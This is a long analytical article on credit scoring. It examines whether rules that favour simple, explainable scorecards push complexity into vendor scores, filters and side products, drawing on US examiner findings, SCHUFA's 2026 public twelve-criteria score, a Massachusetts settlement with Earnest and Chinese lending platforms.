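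Some people's credit files contain too little information to produce a good score. Using only bureau data, FICO tested scorecards and boosted trees on people it normally couldn't score but whose files contained negative information. Both methods performed poorly, with a KS statistic of about 20, compared with more than 63 for card accounts in the main test. The boosted trees initially had a 5% advantage, but it almost disappeared when FICO removed the constraints that kept the scorecard's results intuitive. For these applicants, a more complex model could do little to make up for the missing information.

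### What a refused applicant learns

The small lender refuses our homeowner, who applies with a vendor score of 610. That score earns 0 of a possible 50 points, so it is the main reason for the refusal. The vendor's first reason code is high card balances. The lender passes on the score and this code, but must still explain its own decision.

The two explanations can differ because the lender sorts the vendor score into bands. If paying down the credit cards raised the homeowner's vendor score by 15 points to 625, they would gain 25 points on the lender's scorecard. Another applicant with a vendor score of 640 might receive the same code and also raise it by 15 points, but 655 is in the same band, so they would gain nothing on the scorecard. With a monotone score like Equifax's, acting on the code will not lower the vendor score, but it may not improve the lender's decision.

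The problem gets worse when the lender uses the same information twice, both directly and through a vendor score. Suppose an applicant loses 15 points for debt payments, 8 for card balances and 25 for the vendor score. If card balances account for 10 of those 25 points, the applicant loses 18 points for them in total, and they should rank above debt payments. But the vendor provides only a ranked list of factors, so the lender can't see those 10 points. It sees 8 points for card balances and 15 for debt payments, and may list the reasons in the wrong order.

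A lender could solve this by rerunning the whole calculation with different raw data, but only if the seller gave it access to the model. Or the seller could report how many points each factor took off the score, and the lender could convert those points to its own scale.

### What US examiners found in 2025

CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) covers credit models at car lenders, including ones built with machine learning. Examiners found that these models "in some cases" used more than a thousand input variables, many of which could count as alternative data.

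The examiners worried that variables might act as proxies for race or other protected characteristics, alone or in combination, and a thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs. The lenders had no adequate process to review inputs for possible proxies before choosing them. They kept any variable that contributed to accuracy in their analysis, without requiring an assessment of how much it contributed.

The examiners also found weaknesses in how the lenders selected reasons for refusals. The lenders had not checked that their methods produced accurate results, and the CFPB told them to do so. The lenders later updated their policies and submitted evidence of testing.

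These findings are reliable evidence about the lenders involved, but not about the market as a whole. The CFPB refers to institutions in the plural to protect their identities, so a finding may concern only one company. It also doesn't say how many models had more than a thousand inputs, or how many of those inputs came from vendors. A lender could easily assemble that many from the bureaus' catalogues, but it could also create them itself.

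The findings also suggest that regulation doesn't always push complexity out of the final model. These lenders had the same duty to give reasons as everyone else, yet some put a thousand variables directly into a machine learning model. Affirm, a buy-now-pay-later lender, has started using its own transformer to approve purchases at US checkouts, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026). Some lenders evidently think they can meet the rules without a simple final model.

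### Reasons to buy a score anyway

A small lender often has good reason to trust a bureau score over any model it could build. VantageScore developed its 4.0 model on 45 million anonymised files. A lender with 5,000 loans and the 0.2% default rate in FICO's home-equity example would have ten defaults, too few to fit a reliable scorecard with a dozen characteristics, let alone test one on separate data.

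Buying a score can also make a lender's pipeline easier to check in one respect, because thousands of lenders use the same few products. VantageScore counted more than 2,400 users in the year to June 2016. If a flaw shows up at one lender, the others may be able to find it too. But a widely used score can also spread a mistake to many lenders, and a good national record does not prove that the score works for one lender's customers. US guidance on model risk therefore calls for banks to check a bought model against their own outcomes.

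Vendor scores also predate much of the current regulation. By 2018, FICO had been developing its credit bureau characteristics for 25 years, so it started long before the Federal Reserve issued its model risk guidance, SR 11-7, in 2011. That guidance cannot explain why lenders started to buy scores. The duty to give reasons is a more plausible influence on what vendors put in them, because Congress passed the FCRA in 1970 and ECOA in 1974.

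That duty can keep data out of a score. In Plaid's *CUSTOMER Q&A*, Ethan Dornhelm of FICO recalled a data source that rated people by the quality of the university they had attended. FICO's product team objected that it could not give applicants reason codes for such information. Dornhelm said the company sometimes removes whole groups of features before its analysts see the data.

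## Germany's simplified credit score and the products sold beside it

US sellers have spent decades adapting their scores to the duty to give reasons, so it is hard to tell what any one rule changed. Germany's change was sudden. On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, launched a short, public scorecard to replace a set of large, secret ones. Because the company and its customers stayed the same, this is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether simplifying a score moves complexity elsewhere. But there is no comparison group, and most of SCHUFA's customers were still using the old scores at the launch.

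### The scores before 2026

SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people. Under the system it introduced in 2016, it sold six industry scores, for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecoms companies, retailers and online shops. Consumers who asked for their score received a seventh number, the base score, which was only a general guide and which lenders did not use. They saw their industry scores only if they paid for a fuller report. Blasek (2025), in slides for a German conference, gives the example of someone with a base score of 99.62% and industry scores of 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks and 9988 for online shops.

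Sources disagree about how many criteria went into the old scores. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, gives about 100. Blasek gives more than 250, and *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, Huertas's briefing from the law firm PwC Legal, gives "approximately 250 data attributes". SCHUFA describes five groups of data, such as payment problems and length of credit history, but gives no total. The higher figure has better support. The lower one might refer to a single industry score, though Hesse doesn't explain the figure.

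Blasek notes that people could learn roughly how SCHUFA calculated their old score, for example by "logistic regression", but not which facts counted or how much. That secrecy alone made the old scores black boxes in Rudin's sense, though they may have been simple in form. The reform made the score shorter and public, but it may not have made the type of model simpler.

### Two European rulings on explanations

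For years, people refused credit had trouble finding anyone who accepted responsibility for the decision. Lenders pointed to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA said it only supplied a probability. One woman complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner that she still could not understand how her score was calculated. According to the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, the commissioner declined to act, and a court in Wiesbaden referred her case to the EU's Court of Justice.

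In December 2023 the court ruled in that case, C-634/21, that when a lender draws strongly on a bureau's score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The person scored can then ask for human review, contest the decision and demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the bureau as well as the lender.

The second ruling, C-203/22 of February 2025, concerned what that information must contain. As Huertas summarises the case law, a company must tell people the key factors, their relative weight and the general method, in terms they can understand and challenge, but need not hand over its full algorithm. Two months later, a German regional court applied a similar standard in LG Bayreuth (2025). It held that a bureau must explain which data affect a score, how and with what weight, and that trade secrecy is no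 defence.

None of these courts required a simple model. A bureau could have kept 250 attributes and produced an individual explanation for everyone who asked. But a short points table makes the duty to explain much easier to meet, because it already contains most of the explanation.

SCHUFA gives other reasons for the change. It points out that the old scores dated from 2016, and that people have since taken out more small loans and used comparison websites more. It also says that people want transparency and control over their data. Huertas reports that SCHUFA calls its reforms voluntary, while commentators believe the rulings left it little choice. Changes in borrowing are a good reason to refit an old model, but they do not explain why the new one has only twelve criteria and a public points table. Legal pressure explains that better. Most of that pressure must have come before the second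 ruling, since companies could already test and use the new score from April 2025.

### Twelve criteria that anyone can add up

The new score runs from 100 to 999 points, and each of the twelve criteria contributes points. The table shows the points an invented applicant would get on eight of them. The figures come from SCHUFA, except those for the most recent credit line, which come from Expatica, a website for people living abroad.

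| Criterion | Possible points | Applicant's record | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 100 to 264 | None | 264 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0 to 117 | None | 117 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0 to 99 | Two | 71 |
| Time at current address | 0 to 94 | Ten years | 63 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | Five years | 59 |
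| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | Ten years | 49 |
| Identity check | 0 or 38 | Reported | 38 |
| Most recent credit line | 0 to 36 | Over two years old | 36 |
| **Total for these eight** | **100 to 798** | | **697** |

The other four criteria, which concern loans, can add up to 201 points. The applicant's full score is therefore between 697 and 898.

Because the points add up, the applicant can work out the effect of a change without knowing the rest of the score. An applicant who moved house would lose 63 points and regain the first six after seven months. If the applicant had a payment problem and then settled it, the first line would fall from 264 to 100, then rise to 135 after one year and 152 after two. If the problem is unsettled, SCHUFA calculates no score and just tells the company that the problem exists.

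The points for credit cards look odd, but even a reader who disagrees with the rule can see exactly what it does. Someone without a credit card gets 24 points for that criterion because SCHUFA sees no credit risk. Getting a first card reduces this to zero for six months. After a full year, the card is worth 23 points, one fewer than having no card.

The card also comes close to passing Lipton's stricter test, which requires every input to have a meaning of its own. The inputs are plain facts with little engineering, though SCHUFA counts several enquiries within 28 days as one so that people who compare offers lose fewer points. Outsiders can check some of SCHUFA's claims about the model. For example, SCHUFA says it cut the weight of enquiries from 40% in the old bank score to around 20%, and the two enquiry lines in the table have a combined maximum of 216 points, or 22% of 999.

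The score's predictive accuracy is harder to check. According to Huertas, SCHUFA says that accuracy remains high and that its customers' tests confirm this. It also says that 83% of people stay in the same score class, 9% move up and 8% move down. Those percentages show how similar the two scores are but don't measure how accurate either one is.

### Complaints about a score people can recalculate

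Consumers still complained after SCHUFA published the points. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (June 2026), a report from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May. The cases were chosen because they stood out, so they can't show how common any problem is.

Several people's ratings dropped when SCHUFA switched to the new score, even though nothing in their finances had changed. Some asked SCHUFA for an explanation and got only general information about the method. They cannot work out the reason from the new table alone, because they would also need the old score's weights, which people never received.

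Other complaints were about the criteria. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695. The card gives no points for savings. Another person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. SCHUFA answers that people who have lived somewhere only briefly are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. In Zytek and colleagues' terms for features, time at an address is understandable, but these applicants do not find it meaningful. Their complaints are partly a result of the new openness, since people could hardly object to the weight of an address before they knew it.

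### Why banks have been slow to switch

SCHUFA says around 25% of the companies that used the industry scores now use the new score, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expects about 50% of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to use the new score by the end of 2026. The old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Since the largest customers have switched more slowly, the new score's share of all credit checks may well be lower than its share of customers.

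The transition is long partly because of bank supervision. The German financial supervisor BaFin explained in 2019 that banks often use bureau scores in their internal ratings. Banks therefore generally need approval before they change scores.

To get that approval, a bank has to show that the new score separates good from bad borrowers among its own customers. *The Schufa shadow database*, a banking.vision article by a manager at a consultancy for banks, adds that supervisors typically expect the new score to do this better than the old one. The new score, with twelve criteria, may therefore have to outperform one with about 250. Data protection law encouraged SCHUFA to simplify its score, but the rules on capital models make the simpler score harder for banks to adopt.

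Huertas also advises lenders to check whether twelve criteria are enough for their purposes, or whether they need "supplementary data sources or internal scoring models". Adding either could move complexity from the bureau's score into the rest of a bank's pipeline, though this advice is not evidence of what lenders did.

### A mortgage score and a pool of 40 characteristics

On 30 September 2026 the public broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA sells other products alongside the new score, including a separate mortgage score it has offered to lenders since summer 2025. Lenders request the mortgage score about 300 times a week, according to Hesse's account of the findings.

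The mortgage score uses different criteria and weights from the public one, and SCHUFA plans more special models, as IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) explains. Business customers can also buy aggregated data about a person from a pool of up to 40 characteristics, such as the number of current loans and the size of loan and leasing commitments. Hesse says some large customers buy this data, so it may not be widely available.

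SCHUFA denies that it broke a promise. It says it never announced that it would offer only one score, and that the new score replaces only the six industry scores. Its description of the new score supports this, since the sectors listed match the six old scores and the claim "completely transparent" refers to that score alone. But SCHUFA also says that people and companies now see the same score, so a customer can talk to a bank adviser on an equal footing. That isn't true for a mortgage applicant whose adviser also sees a second score.

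There are good reasons for a separate mortgage model. IT Finanzmagazin, which is otherwise harsh about SCHUFA's conduct, argues that a bank should not assess a €500,000 property loan in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan. It objects that consumers cannot see the additional products as they can see the new score. The consumer federation and AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, made similar criticisms. On these facts, people can see the score used for phone contracts and online shopping more clearly than the one used for mortgages, which may be the largest loans they ever take out.

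### Old records kept for testing

An earlier dispute was about data rather than models. On 15 July 2026, NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA keeps "historical data" on millions of people beyond its official retention periods. The records cover loans, credit cards, insolvencies and debts.

SCHUFA does not deny this, but says companies use the records only to test what score a customer would have had on a past date. Banks want this, according to Banking.vision, because supervisors generally require at least five years of data for an internal rating, and a bank that adopts the new score has only the old one in its files. SCHUFA therefore has to calculate the new score retroactively for the bank's past customers, which it couldn't do with anonymised records. The article's author works for a company that advises banks on such models, but the explanation fits the approval process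 that SCHUFA describes. In this case, supervision of a simple score created a need for a large store of data behind it.

The evidence of concealment is stronger here than for the mortgage score. SCHUFA told the journalists that it leaves out the historical data when people ask for a copy of their records. Ruth Janal, a law professor at the University of Bayreuth, believes the GDPR's right of access plainly covers this data. The consumer federation worries that companies might be tempted to use the old records in real decisions. Banking.vision calls this unrealistic because companies would have current data, but it also calls SCHUFA's reason for leaving out the old records unconvincing. Hesse's data protection commissioner already knew about the practice and had been investigating since spring 2025, but had published no findings when the article appeared.

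### What a refused applicant can demand

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that people are entitled to a detailed explanation of their SCHUFA score only if the score had real consequences for a contract. A court in Dresden had ruled that SCHUFA must disclose, more or less on request, how it weights its criteria. The federal court overturned the Dresden judgments and sent four cases back, as reported in ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

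According to taz's *Schufa muss transparenter werden* (2026), consumers have to prove that this condition is met. The court made the proof easier, however. According to Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), if SCHUFA sends a company a score and a refusal follows soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score caused it, so the applicant does not need the bank's internal records. Hubrig welcomes this but objects that people can no longer examine a score before it harms them.

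The cases concerned the old base score and earlier law. Hubrig argues that they still matter because the court was interpreting the GDPR, which also applies to newer scores. If so, someone refused a mortgage shortly after the bank received SCHUFA's mortgage score could probably demand to know its weights, but curiosity alone would not be enough. The public points table therefore gives people more information than the court would have required for the old score.

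The new section 37a of Germany's data protection act took effect on 20 November. SCHUFA must now disclose what influences its score most, according to Schaaf (2026), in *Schufa*. In June, the consumer federation had asked whether the section would reliably cover every external credit score. A further difficulty arises if a bank buys one of the 40 characteristics in the pool, such as the number of an applicant's loans, and puts it into its own model. SCHUFA has then supplied a fact rather than a score. The bank would have to explain the result under the Consumer Credit Directive, and the applicant would learn little about it from SCHUFA's table.

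### Whether the additional products were new

SCHUFA already sold several scores before the reform. It had six for companies and a seventh for consumers, and the score people saw differed more from the ones lenders used than it does now. SCHUFA also analysed enquiries for signs of fraud, separately from credit scoring.

The mortgage score does seem to be new. Hesse mentions no earlier version, and it went on sale a few months after companies could first use the twelve-criteria score. The timing would fit if lenders wanted to recover detail that the simpler score had lost, but it would fit equally well if SCHUFA had developed a better mortgage product while rebuilding its range. At 300 requests a week, the mortgage score is also used too little to have taken over most of what the old scores did.

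The 40 characteristics are better evidence that complexity moved, although the reports don't establish when SCHUFA began selling them. The old scores could take account of the number, type, duration and scope of a person's borrowing. None of the eight criteria in the table measures how much someone owes, but companies can now buy data on the size of a person's commitments separately. Some information that could once affect the score can therefore reach lenders outside it. If lenders were already buying the same data before 2025, though, the simpler score did not cause them to. SCHUFA's take-up figures can't settle this, because they count the companies that have switched, not how much other data each one buys.

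## Filters and rules that act before or around the score

A lender that uses SCHUFA's public scorecard can still refuse someone before looking at the score, and the reason for that refusal won't appear in the points table. Any readable final model has the same limit, because other steps in the process can decide an application or keep someone from applying.

| Step | Usual form | Effect |
|---|---|---|
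| Marketing selection | Statistical model, with some hand-written exclusions | Decides who receives an offer |
| Identity and fraud checks | Statistical scores and hand-written matching rules | End an application or hold it for review |
| Eligibility rules | Hand-written | Refuse people because of, say, their age, residence or a recent bankruptcy |
| Choice of scorecard | Hand-written rule, sometimes a first score | Decides which characteristics earn points |
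| Price and credit limit | Statistical model plus fixed policy limits | May produce terms the applicant rejects, or no permitted price at all |
| Manual override | Staff judgement | Reverses the model's recommendation or changes the price |

A hand-written rule can still depend on a complex model. If a lender refuses everyone with a fraud score above 80, the rule takes one line, but the lender has to run the fraud model on every applicant.

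An analyst can also use a complex model to find a rule. Suppose boosted trees trained on 200 fields show that losses rise sharply among people whose oldest account is under seven months old and who have made more than four recent enquiries. The lender can turn that into a refusal rule and stop using the trees. Anyone can then apply the rule by hand, but a validator who wants to know why the limit is seven months rather than twelve will need the trees or the loan data. The rule's origin also affects whether SR 26-2 covers it.

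Marketing selection is the hardest step for outsiders to see. Someone who never gets an offer hasn't applied, so Regulation B doesn't entitle them to reasons for being left out. Supervisors can still examine this step, and the CFPB (2024) reported that its credit card examinations had covered lenders' digital marketing and their use of alternative data in it.

### Two conditions for one approval

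Let F(x) equal 1 if an applicant with data x passes the filter and 0 if not, and let S(x) do the same for the scorecard. The lender approves the applicant only if both equal 1:

approve(x) = F(x) × S(x)

The approval rate is therefore also a product:

P(approve) = P(pass filter) × P(pass scorecard, given that they passed the filter)

Suppose 10,000 people apply. A complex filter removes 3,000 of them, and a simple scorecard refuses 1,500 of the remaining 7,000. The lender approves the other 5,500, or 55% of applicants. Only a third of the 4,500 refusals come from the scorecard, so the lender can't use it to explain the rest. A validator who sees only the scorecard's data would find a refusal rate of 21%, but the whole pipeline refuses 45%.

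The scorecard's one-third share of refusals depends partly on the order of the steps. Suppose 1,000 of the people the filter removed would also have failed the scorecard. If the lender ran the scorecard first, it would refuse 2,500 people and the filter would remove another 2,000. The same 5,500 people would get loans, but the scorecard would account for 56% of the refusals. A lender could therefore make its readable scorecard look more important without changing any decision.

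A supervisor could get a steadier measure by asking how many more people the lender would approve without the filter. The answer is 2,000 whether the filter comes before or after the score. To find it, though, the lender must be able to score the people it filtered out, which may require data it had avoided buying.

### How a filter changes the scorecard behind it

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so when it builds its next scorecard, it has no repayment outcomes for anyone the filter removed. This sampling bias can change the points on the scorecard.

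Suppose a lender uses bank transactions to filter applicants. The filter removes people with a recent missed payment unless their account shows a steady monthly surplus. The scorecard does not use the surplus, and the lender accepts everyone who passes the filter.

| Applicants with a missed payment | Number | Would default | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surplus, so removed | 800 | 192 | 24% |
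| Surplus, so accepted | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| All | 1,000 | 204 | 20.4% |

Among people with no missed payment, 5% default. On the scale of the homeowner's card, a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by about 46 points, all else equal. But the lender sees only the 200 people with a missed payment whom it accepted, and they default almost as rarely as everyone else, so the new card subtracts only about 6 points.

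Six points is correct for people who pass this filter. If the lender later loosens or removes the filter, the card will badly underestimate the risk of the additional people who get through. A validator cannot detect this by reading the card, because its accuracy depends on a filter that does not appear on it. The homeowner's own card may have the same flaw, since its data also came from a screened population.

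Lenders try to correct the problem by using reject inference, a set of techniques that assign outcomes to rejected cases (Kozodoi, 2019, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*). In self-learning, for example, a model predicts outcomes for some of the rejected applicants, and the lender adds those applicants to the training data, treating the predictions as real outcomes.

*Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) covers several other approaches, including augmentation, which gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. In the example, the lender accepted one in five people with a missed payment, so each would count five times. Their 12 defaults would count as 60 out of 1,000, which is still 6%. Augmentation corrects the mix of applicants but assumes that similar people default at the same rate whether or not the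 lender accepted them. That assumption fails here because the filter used information that the scorecard lacks. Adding the surplus to the scorecard would not help either, because the lender accepted nobody with a missed payment and no surplus, so it has no such applicants to reweight.

Heckman's two-stage model deals with this more directly. It first models who gets accepted, then uses the result to adjust the model of default. A lender can also buy bureau data on how applicants it rejected repaid other lenders, although that isn't realistic for every institution.

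These repairs have a mixed record. Kozodoi found that an adjusted form of self-learning beat earlier strategies on a real credit dataset. But in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) concluded that reject inference is difficult and has "modest potential" to improve scorecards. They saw more promise in correcting how lenders evaluate scorecards, because a test on accepted applicants covers only some of the people a scorecard has to score.

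### Knockout rules at a student lender

A Massachusetts settlement describes a pipeline with filters in unusual detail. On 10 July 2025, Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). The company denies the state's allegations.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes three stages, called "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two included knockout rules, which were thresholds an applicant had to meet to be eligible. Until June 2023, one rule automatically refused anyone without at least a green card. It ran before people submitted a full application, and nobody assessed whether they could repay.

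Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard with variables and weights that people chose. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model on approvals and prices, although written policy required senior approval for exceptions. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to weigh them. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The state also alleges that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate these refinancing decisions. If so, some of the underwriters' judgement ended up in the model.

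Earnest did not always give applicants the true reason for a refusal. Staff chose reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes omitted educational variables, even though the models used them. If the real reason was missing, staff picked another. The state calls this unfair and deceptive, but does not allege that Earnest left reasons out to hide its rules.

Earnest's settlement requires "methods to ensure the use of interpretable models" for underwriting. This goes further than federal law but binds only one company. Earnest must also keep an inventory of its knockout rules, with the features and thresholds in each, and test the rules every year for compliance with fair lending law. The inventory's listed contents do not include how Earnest chose each threshold, so a rule that came from a complex model could look the same as one a manager made up.

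This case shows that a lender can use filters outside its final model to refuse people and can explain those refusals poorly, but not that a demand for simplicity created the filters. The lender applied them before a scorecard that was already fairly simple, and the settlement does not link them to the duty to give reasons.

### Chinese platforms that screen borrowers for banks

In China, online platforms do much of the screening. They find borrowers, assess them and pass them to banks, in a market worth more than 6 trillion yuan (about $884 billion), according to CCPIT, the country's trade promotion council. One large platform, Qfin Holdings (2026), uses machine learning and offers lenders "preliminary credit assessment" among other services. In its second-quarter results, Qfin Holdings (2026) reported 168 partner institutions, 301.8 million consumers with potential credit needs and 65.6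 million users with approved credit lines. Many of the consumers without approved credit lines may never have applied, so the difference between the last two figures doesn't measure refusals.

If a platform's models screen out some applicants before a bank sees them, the bank could use a short scorecard and still depend heavily on those models.

Shi (2026), in *拆除多层分销、API导流“暗门” 中小助贷机构面临出局风险*, reports that after a first lender refused an applicant, some platforms passed the applicant's details to other platforms. Others sent applications to lenders through a background data link, so the borrower never left the original page and might not know who was lending. A bank employee told Shi that each intermediary took a commission, which borrowers ultimately paid.

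Chinese regulators have responded mainly by specifying which company must carry out each step, and less by restricting the model's form. A 2021 notice required banks to assess the risk of internet loans independently, according to China Policy's *red lines for commercial bank internet loans*. A 2022 notice also required banks to verify identity themselves and obtain complete and accurate data for their risk assessments, as Quan, Zhu and colleagues (2022) explain in *解码互联网贷款新通知释放的监管讯号*.

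The central bank also requires personal information collected by data companies to pass through a licensed personal credit bureau before it reaches lenders, according to Caixin Global's *How China's Personal Credit Reporting Rule Upended an Industry* (2023). There were two such bureaus then, and Caixin Global's *Fourth Personal Credit Bureau Established in Shanghai Exploring New Business Models* (2025) reports on a fourth. The People's Bank of China's *PBC Officials Answer Press Questions* confirms that the credit reporting rules also apply to platforms whose help with lending counts as credit reporting. To protect personal information, regulation openly added a stage to the pipeline.

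Another rule, in force since October 2025, limits a borrower's total cost to 24% a year when banks lend through platforms. A platform manager told Shi (2026), in *助贷新规半年考*, that the company's system rejects anyone whose risk would require a higher rate. Although the limit is a single number, the platform has to estimate each applicant's risk to apply it. As a rough illustration of the effect, an industry veteran told Shi that perhaps seven in ten people who saw an advert used to end up with a loan, and only three or four do now.

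Banks have also cut back their partnerships. Jilin Yillion Bank had 56 customer-acquisition partners in November 2024 and 10 in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Internet-facilitated lending entering new phase* (2026).

Under new marketing rules that took effect on 30 September 2026, platforms may no longer help assess how much someone can borrow, according to the lawyers Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) in *大一统的尝试*. Platforms must send applicants to the lender's own site and may not pass them to another marketing platform. The lawyers expect platforms only to display information, collect expressions of interest and transfer customers, while the lender assesses and approves applications. They say it is unclear how strictly regulators will define a lender's "own" site.

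Platforms can still use algorithms to choose who sees a loan advert, as long as users can opt out of personalisation. Some credit screening could therefore move into marketing, where people who are not shown an advert would not know they had been screened out. It is too early to tell whether this is happening.

### Why lenders filter

There is no direct evidence that explanation rules cause lenders to add filters. Neither the Massachusetts settlement nor the Chinese accounts link a filter to a demand for readable models. In the United States, a lender that moved a refusal into a filter would still have to explain the refusal under Regulation B. A lender might gain more by turning a model into fixed rules that fall outside model-risk guidance, but the Massachusetts case does not show that Earnest did this.

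Lenders have ordinary reasons to filter applicants, such as preventing fraud. Someone who applies with a stolen identity is scored on the victim's record, so even an excellent scorecard may approve them. The lender needs a separate check on whether the applicant is who they claim to be.

Filters also save money. If a bureau report costs $3, removing 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants before ordering reports saves $9,000, or about $1.64 for each of the 5,500 approved loans. An early refusal can also help the applicant by avoiding a lender enquiry that may lower their score with other lenders.

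Sometimes the law decides who is eligible. Under China's new marketing rules, banks that may operate only in certain regions have to check where a customer is. A scorecard is the wrong tool for this because an applicant outside the permitted region could still pass by earning enough points for income and payment history. The lender needs a separate rule that applies whatever the applicant's score.

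## Do the rules cause the layering?

Rules that favour simple models probably influence where some lenders put complexity. But the evidence does not show that the rules cause layered pipelines, in which complex features, scores or filters surround a simple final model. The closest thing to confirmation of such an influence comes from FICO, which says it puts nonlinear combinations into scorecards because regulators are used to the kind of explanation scorecards give. One seller's motive is weak evidence of what other companies would do without the rules, since they would still want accurate predictions, cheap fraud checks and a bureau's data on millions of people.

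### What a causal test would need

A convincing test needs a rule change that pushes some lenders towards simple models and leaves a comparison group alone. It also needs a measure of complexity across the whole pipeline, taken in both groups before and after the change. The effect of the rule is then the difference between two changes:

effect = (change at affected lenders) − (change at unaffected lenders)

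Suppose a regulator tells banks, but not other lenders, to use scorecards. Before the rule, the average input draws on four raw fields in both groups. Two years later, it draws on ten fields at the banks and nine at the other lenders. A researcher who looked only at the banks would conclude that the rule added six fields per input. But the other lenders added five without the rule, so the estimated effect of the rule is only one. Something else that affected both groups, such as cheaper software for making features, explains the other five.

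Counting fields is a crude measure, since some features that use many fields are easy to understand. The researcher could instead fit the same type of final model twice, once on the lender's usual inputs and once on the raw data, and record how much less accurate it is on the raw data. If a rule moves complexity out of the final model, that gap should grow. Usually only the lender and its examiners have the data to calculate it.

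None of the evidence on consumer credit cited here meets all three conditions, though a study that does may exist. The modellers at BBVA and Deloitte described common practice, with no rule change to compare it against. SCHUFA's reform has a date, but there is no comparison group and no record of what else its customers buy. Blattner and colleagues simulated different policies on real credit files, but did not observe how lenders respond to a rule.

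US supervisors relaxed their guidance on model risk in April 2026, which may make it possible to test whether the rules cause layering. The new guidance is mainly relevant to large banks, so the pressure to keep models simple may have fallen more for smaller ones. If that pressure was causing layering, smaller banks should now start to move complexity back into their final models faster than large banks do. The comparison would be imperfect because large banks also have bigger modelling teams, and all lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit.

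### How much accuracy a simple model gives up

A lender has little reason to work around a simplicity rule if a simple model predicts almost as well as a complex one. Chen and colleagues provide one of the more detailed comparisons, using the home-equity records behind the homeowner's card. Their two-layer additive risk model sorts 23 inputs into ten groups, such as missed payments or the age of the applicant's accounts. Each group has its own small scoring model, which estimates the risk of default from that group alone:

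rₖ = σ(bₖ + points for the inputs in group *k*)

The second layer combines the ten estimates into one:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and the b terms are constants. The weights α cannot be negative, so a higher risk in one group never lowers the overall risk. For one example applicant with a predicted default risk of 95.2%, missed payments and account age are the two groups that contribute most.

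The researchers compared this model with others, first on the original inputs and then on inputs cut into bands. The table shows the chance that each model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Original inputs | Banded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
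| Two-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Single-layer additive model | – | 0.805 |
| Two-layer additive model | – | 0.806 |

On the original inputs, XGBoost beats logistic regression by 0.011. Banding the inputs improves logistic regression by 0.030 and eliminates XGBoost's lead. A lender with these data would therefore gain more from working on its features than from replacing its scorecard with boosted trees, regardless of the rules. The bands also stay readable because each one uses a single field.

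Banding helps the neural network even more, so making up for the limits of a linear equation isn't its only benefit. Part of the gain may come from how it handles missing values, which these records mark with codes such as −9. Banding gives each code its own yes-or-no input, whereas treating −9 as an ordinary number would distort a model's predictions.

The second layer adds only 0.001 to the accuracy score of the single-layer version, which is essentially a large scorecard. Chen and colleagues value the extra layer mainly because users can read ten partial risk estimates instead of one long sum. Designers can therefore add a layer to make a model easier to understand, even when there is no rule to evade.

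Schwartz and colleagues also found almost no gap between simple and complex models on Lending Club's loans. Their test was harder because they trained the models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans made from August 2015 to December 2018, much as a lender has to use past loans to score future applicants. When they cut an explainable boosting machine's inputs from 87 to 20, its score fell by only 0.002.

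Both comparisons may understate the incentive to use complex models, because the data already included scores from other models. The home-equity records include the external risk estimate, and in the Lending Club data the borrower's FICO score was one of the two most important inputs in every model. Both sets of borrowers had also been through a screening step. A bought score that already summarises much of the credit file leaves less for the final model to add, so a small gap between final models does not show that the whole task is simple.

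Other research points to larger gains. Schwartz and colleagues consider it well established that boosted trees outperform logistic regression in credit scoring, although the trees' lead in their own test was tiny. They cite Alonso and Carbo (2020, 2021), who found that machine learning could reduce a bank's capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. On a portfolio that requires €1 billion of capital, that would free €124 million to €170 million.

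A modest improvement in ranking can produce a large capital saving because the capital requirement rises steeply at low probabilities of default and more slowly at high ones. In a simplified formula where the charge is the square root of the default probability in per cent, two borrowers both rated at 2% have a combined charge of 2 × √2, or 2.83. If a better model rates one at 0.5% and the other at 3.5%, the combined charge is √0.5 + √3.5, or 2.58, which is 9% less even though the average risk is still 2%.

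That saving gives European banks a stronger reason to layer than the accuracy gains alone. A bank gets it only if supervisors approve the model that produces the estimates. If they resist a complex final model, the bank could try to keep a logistic regression and use machine learning to prepare its inputs, a use for which the EBA recommends lighter checks. This motive is plausible, but the studies of capital savings do not test whether banks act on it.

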